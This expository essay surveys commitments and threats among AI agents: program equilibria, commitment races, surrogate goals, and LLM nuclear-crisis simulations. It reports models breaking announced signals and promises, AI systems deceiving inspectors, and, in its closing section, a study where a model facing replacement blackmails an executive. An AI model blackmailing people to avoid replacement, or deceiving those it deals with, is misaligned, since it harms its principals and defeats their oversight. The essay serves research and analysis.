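Cooper and Kühn estimate that, when the sellers could talk only beforehand, a seller who had explicitly threatened a harsh enough punishment was 40 per cent less likely to cheat, and one who had received such a threat was 26 per cent less likely. A version that allowed only a fixed set of messages was much less effective at preventing cheating. The sellers could still threaten each other, but they tended to choose punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

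The theory partly predicted what happened after a seller cheated. Sellers who could talk between rounds tried to avoid the punishment, with some success, and cheats lost less money than in any other version of the experiment with communication. But their victims also used the chat to reproach them, often and enthusiastically. Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches took the place of the missing financial punishment.

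If so, the victims had found a punishment of the kind van Damme described. Scolding a cheat does the victim no harm and may even be a pleasure, so the cheat has little to offer in return for silence. In a laboratory, scolding was enough to keep people cooperating for a profit of 60 when cheating offered 114. But a government or a large company that stood to gain billions by cheating would probably put up with a scolding.

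## Software agents that can verify each other's commitments

A stake, a delegate or a contract makes a threat credible only if the target can see it and the demander cannot secretly undo it. Computer programs might meet both conditions better than people, because a program's code determines what it will do, and another program can read that code before acting. Open-source game theory studies players who commit themselves in this way.

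### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other as a text file. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first round of Myerson's game, two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. If both players submit the same program, which is friendly if the other program is an exact copy of itself and aggressive otherwise, both get 30. A player who submits anything else meets an aggressive opponent and gets at most 20, so neither gains by switching. The players also cannot renegotiate between a betrayal and its punishment, because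 the program reacts to the other program's code rather than its past actions.

The exact-copy program is fragile because even an extra space in the code makes it a different text. If two firms separately wrote programs meant to cooperate, the programs would almost certainly not match, and the firms would get 20 each.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behaviour, however that program is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking what the other program would do. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and does whatever the other program does in the simulation. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without checking. The program simulating that one copies it, and so on back up the chain, so both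 players cooperate. The chain is 20 programs long on average if ε is 5 per cent, and would never end if ε were zero.

In Myerson's game, an opponent that is always aggressive gets 50 when this program is friendly by chance and 20 when it is not. With ε at 5 per cent, the opponent averages 21.5, well below the 30 it would get by being friendly. Aggression would be the better choice only if ε were above one third. This robustness slightly lowers the average payoff of the program's owner against an aggressive opponent, from 20 to 19. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

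Another solution is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will be friendly, and is friendly only if it finds one. Two such programs will be friendly to each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs are friendly. If it were provable, both programs would find a proof and be friendly, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs are friendly.

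The players do not have to agree on a method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that a program that simulates its opponent and one that looks for proofs also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. Researchers can now prove such claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains Lean proofs of what happens in every pairing of eight short programs. People wrote some of the proofs and an AI agent wrote others.

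*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that Oesterheld's program does not work well with more than two players because it can run only one simulation without risking an endless chain. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. The programs occasionally cooperate without simulating anyone, but the number of simulations could still grow faster than this reduces it.

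### Good and bad agreements alike

Programs like these can enforce many outcomes besides mutual friendliness. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) constructed a set of conditional commitments for any two-player game with a finite number of actions. These can support every achievable pair of average payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it as much as possible. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can still choose an action without making one.

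In Kalai and colleagues' model, each commitment responds to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. This avoids the contradictions that can arise when commitments respond to actions. For example, if two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues also use the example of a couple hiring divorce lawyers. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everybody else, so hiring one is a commitment to cooperate with a spouse who does the same.

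Some agreements need a lottery. In one of their games, two players can each fight for a prize or relinquish it:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without commitments, both fight and get 2 each. If a fair coin decided who took the prize, they would average 5 each, but neither may trust the other to toss it. Instead, they can agree to each submit a sealed number, 1 or 2, with A taking the prize if the numbers match and B taking it if they differ. A player who picks at random makes the odds even, whatever the other picks. If either refuses to sign the agreement, both fight. If the players randomised separately, as in Tennenholtz's version, the best equal result would be just over 3 each, because sometimes both would fight and sometimes both would give up the prize.

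The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the worked example, the target can always limit its loss to 40 by yielding, and the demander can always get 0 by backing down. Conditional commitments can therefore support an outcome where the target hands over the asset, or one where it refuses and nothing happens. They can also support an arrangement in which the harm occurs one time in ten, the target yields three times in ten, and the demander backs down the rest of the time. The demander then averages 11 and the target −22. Both would do better if the demander also backed down in the cases where it inflicts the harm, but neither can gain by changing its own commitment alone.

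Players who can make commitments therefore still have to work out which ones to make. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, so they need to talk first.

### What the other side has to check

Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees that the code each side reads is the code that runs, and that nobody can replace it before it acts. Rivals with their own computers have no such guarantee. The demander in the worked example could show the target a program that inflicts the harm after any refusal while running one that backs down. It could also run the program it had shown and, to save 10, switch it off after the target refuses. Unless the target can rule out both, the program gives it little more reason to yield than a spoken threat would.

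A promise of restraint needs a further check, because even if a program provably stops once the target complies, its owner could still start another program with a new demand.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys ways that advanced AI systems might make their commitments believable. Leskelä doubts that they will do this simply by reading one another's code. Today's systems learn their behaviour through training, and what they learn is harder to interpret than the compact designs researchers once imagined. Leskelä compares the problem to predicting an animal's behaviour from a map of its brain. Scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of one species of worm but still cannot predict much of what it does. An AI system might rebuild itself in a more readable form to win others' trust, but before doing so it could change something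 in its surroundings that inspectors would miss.

Several AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them has, and let it judge whether each system intends to keep its commitments. This might take more resources than the resulting agreements were worth. Using existing links between systems would take fewer resources. If system A can check system B because they share components, and B trusts system C because of their past dealings, A and C can make an agreement through B.

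Leskelä also considers devices used in human standoffs. A simple automatic mechanism is comparatively easy to inspect, but it can't represent a complicated agreement. A delegate with different goals may be just as hard to understand as its principal, unless the principal trains it for a single negotiation while the other side watches. Repeated dealings are weak evidence of trustworthiness if the stakes keep rising, because a system could behave honestly until it had a chance to eliminate its rivals.

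Most of these methods suit cooperation better than threats, because they require the other side's help. Two trading partners both want an inspection that will let them trade, but a target doesn't want to help a demander prove that it will inflict harm, and may decline to look. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages. Crude automatic devices are an exception, because they are well suited to destruction and a target may be able to see how they work without an elaborate procedure. Declining to look is also dangerous if the demander has already committed itself.

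Agents can still deceive each other when their code is readable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which AI agents based on language models behaved both cooperatively and deceptively in open-source games.

Organisations that use AI agents may not want them to make unbreakable commitments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts, which are programs that enforce an agreement automatically, and a record of each agent's past conduct. The record is useful only if an agent cannot start again under a new identity. The framework also recommends that a person approve any irreversible commitment and that large commitments have a cancellation period. Both are sensible precautions against a mistaken or exploited agent, but they also give the other side a reason to wait and see whether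 the commitment survives.

### The race to commit first

Verification does not settle who gets to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that some AI systems might hurry to commit before they have thought enough about the consequences. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected results and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will make a threat whenever it expects to benefit, and will give in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more threats. When two such agents face each other, each therefore wants to commit first.

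The order of commitments depends on what each agent knows about the other's commitment when it chooses its own, not on clock time. An agent that can predict its rival in detail may learn of a commitment the rival has not yet made, and then find that its best response is to give way. It may therefore prefer to commit without investigating the rival at all. Human bargainers can also make incompatible commitments, but they usually find it harder to bind themselves permanently than a system that can alter its own code.

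In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. They later have to divide 100 units of computing power, and the first can use all 100 but the second only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for fair division, maximises the product of the two sides' gains and gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, each will regard the other's claim as bullying and they will fight, although both set out only to defend themselves.

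One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would have to choose while still ignorant, because waiting to learn more would let the other side commit first. Another objection is that costly fights are rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that people live under laws and worry about their reputations, while an AI system might find it easier to make a devastating threat and might be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo presents this as a possibility worth preparing for and describes the claims as "weakly held".

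A target can also make greed unprofitable without refusing every greedy demand. Suppose a demander insists on $6 out of $10 and the target thinks $5 is fair. The target can accept with a probability just below five sixths. The demander then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for half. This resembles the refusal policy that functional decision theory recommends, but it loses less when deterrence fails.

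The policy deters only a demander that expected it. A demander that committed itself assuming the target would give way will still ask for $6, and one time in six neither side gets anything. The policy also doesn't settle the disagreement about what is fair. If the target believes that it deserves $6 itself, it must accept the demand with a probability below two thirds, so the two sides will fail to agree more than a third of the time, which is wasteful, though better than certain war.

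*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a blog post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The author still claimed, more modestly, that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

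Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for this kind of race. It divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each side can restrict the program it will use, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. In the second, each side knows which program the other has committed to, and the programs either settle the dispute or fail to.

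A partial restriction lets a side rule out some behaviour early and leave the rest until it knows more. For example, it might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a certain theory of rational choice. A side that is not yet ready to commit can also protect itself by closing a communication channel. If the rival knows that news of a high demand will not arrive, it cannot expect to gain by making the demand first. But the rival may close its own channel for the same reason, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

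The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, only two sides are involved, and neither has private information of the kind Fearon studied. It does not assume that the sides will reach an equilibrium, whereas in the folk theorem each player's commitment is the best response to what the other has chosen. Two systems that commit before learning about each other may both guess wrong about the other's commitment.

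### Making a failed threat harmless

If agents cannot be sure of avoiding incompatible commitments, they can try to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of their principals worse off, whatever would have happened without the change. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

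The leading example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent but does not itself care about, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of one the principal does care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

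In the worked example, the target delegates its decision to an agent that treats the demander's burning 10 of its own money as seriously as the harm of 100. The demander can now make either threat. The payoffs below are those of the demander and the agent's principal:

| | Threat to inflict the harm | Threat to burn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 40, −40 | 40, −40 |
| Agent refuses, demander carries out the threat | −10, −100 | −10, 0 |
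| Agent refuses, demander backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The demander's payoffs are the same in both columns. If it has committed itself and the agent refuses one time in five, it averages 30 with either threat. The target averages −52 under the threat of harm but −32 under the threat to burn money, because it loses the asset four times in five either way, but a refused threat to burn money does it no harm. The same holds for any other rate of refusal, so nobody has to estimate the rate before adopting the surrogate goal.

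A target that commits never to yield also hopes to avoid the harm, but at the demander's expense, so the demander has a reason to resist by committing sooner. A surrogate goal gives the demander no such reason, but it also gives it little reason to switch threats, since both are worth the same to it. The target can provide one by making its agent respond to a threat that takes slightly less to carry out. If burning 9 is enough, the demander saves 1 every time it has to carry out a threat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* accordingly describes a successor that cares slightly more about the new goal than about the original one.

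The agent could instead yield less readily to the threat of harm, which would also make the surrogate threat more attractive to a demander. But a demander that had not noticed the surrogate goal would then be refused more often and might inflict more harm.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. For some cases, they found efficient ways to determine whether such an improvement exists, and they showed that the problem is computationally hard for others.

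### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes programs with a safe Pareto improvement built in. Each program contains a default plan and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. Each program first computes what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If both rules give the same replacement for that outcome, and it is better for both sides, the programs carry it out. Otherwise each follows its default plan.

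Suppose two agents are dividing an asset worth 40, and each has committed to demanding 24. By default, they fight and each loses 100. Their replacement rules might instead give each agent the 16 it would have had by accepting the other's demand, with the remaining 8 going to waste. Neither had to lower its demand in advance, so neither made itself easier to exploit.

Here too, expecting renegotiation can change what the agents do beforehand. If each agent knows that it will get at least what the other's demand leaves over, it risks nothing by demanding the whole asset. If its rival demands 16, an agent gets 24 whether it asks for 24 or for all 40, because the rule replaces the fight. If both reason like this, both demand 40 and get nothing, which is better than losing 100 but worse than the 20 each could have had.

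The arrangement therefore works as intended only if the agents choose their demands as though they would still have to fight. One way to ensure this is to fix the demands before the parties know whether renegotiation will be available. Surrogate goals raise the same issue, except that the goal is already in place when the bargaining starts. The principal then no longer fears the consequences of refusing a threat and may be tempted to make its agent stubborn, so it should leave the bargaining decisions to an agent that takes the surrogate threat seriously.

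Designers could also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system ever to change its goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk made this concern part of its research agenda in April 2026. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a plan for testing whether AI models already behave or reason in ways that would prevent these improvements.

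### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They used 101 scenarios generated with GPT-4 and corrected by hand. Each contained an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business; a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money; and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should yield to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would have yielded to the ordinary one, and should not become more willing to yield to the pointless one.

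They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
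- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The procedure's three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that decided in the last step whether to yield did not know that the original threat was only to burn money. If it had known, it might have refused because the user would come to no harm. If the first two steps work perfectly, its answer must match the one it would have given to an ordinary threat.

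Fine-tuning matched the responses best. The three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Models fine-tuned on their own earlier answers did better than those fine-tuned on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The ranking changed when Oesterheld and colleagues looked for side effects. An agent that cares about burning money might waste effort preventing it when nobody has made a threat, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. They tested for this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when it could not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard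 ability tests, while the other methods had little or no effect. Overall, the results favour the three-step procedure.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared. All the fine-tuning was on GPT-3.5 and dates from April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, so the gap between the methods may not have lasted.

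In early trials of the experiment, some models seemed never to yield to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and others yielded to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote instructions to make the models' answers more varied and more sensible, a preparation that a real negotiation would not have. The results therefore show whether a model can treat two threats alike, but not whether it bargains well. The models could also only yield or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

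No demander in the experiment had to decide which threat to make. In practice, a surrogate goal protects the target only if the demander believes the agent has it, and the target has an obvious motive to cheat. The target could advertise a surrogate goal but secretly tell its agent to ignore threats to burn money, since carrying them out would not harm the target.

Even a small doubt about whether the surrogate goal is genuine can defeat the scheme. Suppose the agent yields to the threat of harm four times in five, which is worth 30 to the demander, and a genuine surrogate goal makes it yield equally often to the threat to burn 10. If there is any chance that the goal is fake, the demander does better to threaten the harm. If a genuine agent instead yields to the surrogate threat nine times in ten, that threat is worth 35 when the goal is genuine and −10 when it is fake. The demander will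 then prefer the surrogate threat as long as the chance of a fake is below one in nine. The target averages −36, which is still better than −52. A target that cannot open its agent to inspection can therefore make up for only a little distrust by being easier to coerce.

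## How language models make and judge threats

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models make threats and judge a rival's, whereas the models in the surrogate-goal experiment only had to respond to threats. He cast OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers.

### The simulated crises

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. Models could also make conditional threats about later turns.

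The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne showed them only verbal descriptions but gave each action a number: 100 for all-out conventional war, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for threatening major cities and 1000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

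A threat could therefore win territory even if the rival did not believe it. Payne limited this effect by scoring a threat to cities as 350 until one side had crossed the 450 mark, after which the threat counted in full. In an ordinary standoff, a threat gains nothing unless the target yields.

Nine games ran until somebody won or 40 turns had passed. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out games against copies when counting wins, but includes them in the comparison of signals and actions:

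| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went beyond signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

### Whether the models did as they announced

Claude's signals were reliable only when little was at stake. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the actions scored below 200. It went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of actions that scored between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high.

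Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Payne counts an action as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal. At the bottom of the scale, a model could announce artillery exchanges on the border (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still be scored as matching. The nuclear options are mostly 100 points or more apart, so going one step further than announced usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the results by action also makes extreme actions more likely to lie above their signals. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the same scoring applied to all three. On average, Claude acted 27 points above its signals and GPT-5.2 acted 8 points below.

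The paper is also inconsistent about when a model saw its rival's signal. According to one appendix, the model saw it after both sides had acted, but another describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first account is right, a signal could not influence the receiving model's move that turn and could only build a record for later turns.

### Whether the threats worked

The rival de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. After actions scoring 450 or more, it de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, and 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to an appendix. Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the turn after 77 of them (27 per cent).

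Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The count of conditional threats does not establish this, because the other 208 cases include those where the rival carried on as before, and a deterrent threat may have succeeded in such a case. In one game, Claude warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory or strategic forces would bring an overwhelming response. If Gemini had continued its conventional campaign without a nuclear launch, the threat would have worked, but Payne would have counted it as a failure.

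The figures also lack a baseline. The 27 per cent rate of de-escalation after threats would suggest that threats helped if rivals de-escalated 10 per cent of the time without being threatened, but that threats made matters worse if they did so 40 per cent of the time. Any comparison would also have to account for models' tendency to make threats when a crisis is already getting worse.

The conditional threats give little support to the idea that a record of following through makes a threat more effective. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to back them up, while Claude made only 34 and acted more consistently with them. Rivals de-escalated at similar rates, after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, although Payne finds that they dismissed GPT-5.2's threats in their written assessments and took Claude's seriously.

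Payne also argues that when both sides found each other credible, conflict came sooner. His evidence is the three games that models played against themselves. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Because each model played itself only once, the games cannot separate the effect of credibility from the effect of the model.

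### Reputation and the deadline

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model, because it had acquired a reputation for restraint. It had the larger nuclear arsenal in these games, but its rivals predicted that it would not use its weapons and kept advancing. In the terms of the worked example, the harm was large but *p* was close to zero.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200. It reached the 450 mark in all of its games with a deadline, compared with only 17 per cent of those without one. Its rivals still judged it by its earlier behaviour. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude had almost enough territory to win outright. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

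In Daryl Press's account of how leaders judge threats, a rival's present interests can be a better guide than its record. Claude seems to have missed that GPT-5.2's interests had changed because it was about to lose for good. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private notes on the last turn before the deadline that there was "no future turn to recover". The other side had no future turn in which to retaliate either, so, as in the last town of the chain-store story, nothing done at that point could affect later play. The games without a deadline also had a possible last turn, turn 40. On that turn Claude made its most striking departure from a signal, announcing a nuclear deployment worth 175 and then making a threat worth 850.

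A real leader would have to live in the country after the deadline, so the simulation probably exaggerates the temptation to strike at the end. The simulation still shows that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of what it will do in another.

Payne's most dramatic example of a model using its reputation is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 accurately signalled the action it chose, whatever its earlier behaviour had led Gemini to expect. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, it signalled 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and chose the same action. A random accident then raised the action to 1000, a full nuclear war.

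The reversal rests on twelve games, of which GPT-5.2 won six and lost six. If deadlines had made no difference, its wins would still be split at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6 per cent of the time. The two groups of games also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines included a feared first strike and a threatened overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. However, he does not list that scenario among the open-ended ones.

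### No concessions

Eight of the 30 available actions were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender. The rules suggest a simpler explanation. A concession had a lower number than any other action, so it usually gave up territory at once. In return, the model could at most hope that its rival would stop, and the rules included no way to end a game by agreement. In the worked example's terms, yielding meant losing 40 while *r* remained high.

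The instructions also discouraged backing down. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would cause their allies to defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The profile of one leader described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictability was a deliberate tool, but it was partly repeating its brief, so this is weak evidence that models discover the madman theory for themselves. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the instructions did not fully determine their behavior, but all three models still refused every concession. No people played the game, so we do not know whether people would have conceded.

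The simulation also tested restraint through accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only that model was told. There were 46 accidents, and none of the models ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the instructions invited them to consider mentioning it. Some planned to exploit the impression the accident had made. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which would make a promise to hold back harder to believe. An explanation might not have helped much, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have given the same one.

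A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objected that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament, and both games ended before either side could respond. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The critic also objected to headlines reporting that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure counts any game in which either side reached level 450 at least once. Even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

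### Whether the aggression comes from the models or the game

Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to escalate in simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces this tendency to their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published texts may therefore have learned from the threats without any record of the hesitation behind them.

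In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of how the game is set up. They ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

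This is a useful challenge to Payne, whose players all had a contest to win, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objectives and the form of the moves separately.

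Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest large test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), examined single decisions. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

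All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. It takes many trials to describe the character of a model that answers inconsistently, but Payne's descriptions of the three models are based on 14 games each. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when given added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

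Wording also affected how models reacted to pressure in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026). Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and the chance of a peaceful outcome halved. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level, at least in English. The increased escalation fits Payne's finding that threats seldom led to retreat, although a sentence in a prompt differs from a threat by another player who can carry it out.

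These experiments give better evidence of how models respond to a description of a crisis than of a settled willingness to fight, because nothing was at stake in them. A model that advises officials could still be dangerous if its recommendations change with the wording, since officials in a real crisis may describe the situation in the most alarming terms.

### Promises in simpler games

A promise is easier to study in a game with fixed payoffs, which show what a player gains by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard games, each played once. The models acted against their public announcements in about 56.6 per cent of cases.

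Shi and colleagues sorted these broken promises by whether they helped the player, the group, both or neither, and not all of them were selfish. For most of the models, the written reasoning contained no acknowledgement that the player was breaking a promise.

Game theory does not predict that players will always keep such promises. If the first round of Myerson's game were played on its own, a self-interested player would break a promise to be friendly. When models often break promises in such games, they are not treating an announcement as binding in itself, which is a reason to add a stake or another penalty for breaking it.

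Repeating the game gives players a reason to protect their reputations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, a player made a private plan, then a public announcement, and then its choice. In the games with the most deception, over 90 per cent of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan. In those cases the player announced something it did not plan to do, unlike the demander in the worked example, who changes plan when the time comes to act.

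The same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every promise in another, so a test of honesty in one setting is a poor guide to honesty in another. Some models treated an announcement as a commitment and others as mere talk. When the two kinds met, one earned more than the other from the first round, and ten rounds of experience did not close the gap. In a standoff between agents from different companies, one side might announce restraint without meaning it as a promise, and the other might take it as one.

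### Blackmail by a model facing replacement

In Payne's crises, the instructions made the model a party to a conflict. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) gave models a chance to make a threat on their own behalf. In the best-known scenario, a model about to be replaced discovers that a company executive is having an affair. Claude wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair to his wife and superiors. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from the study.

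Anthropic tested models from several companies and found that those from every major provider showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. According to Anthropic, the models chose these actions through deliberate reasoning, not confusion. At the time, the company knew of no such case outside an experiment.

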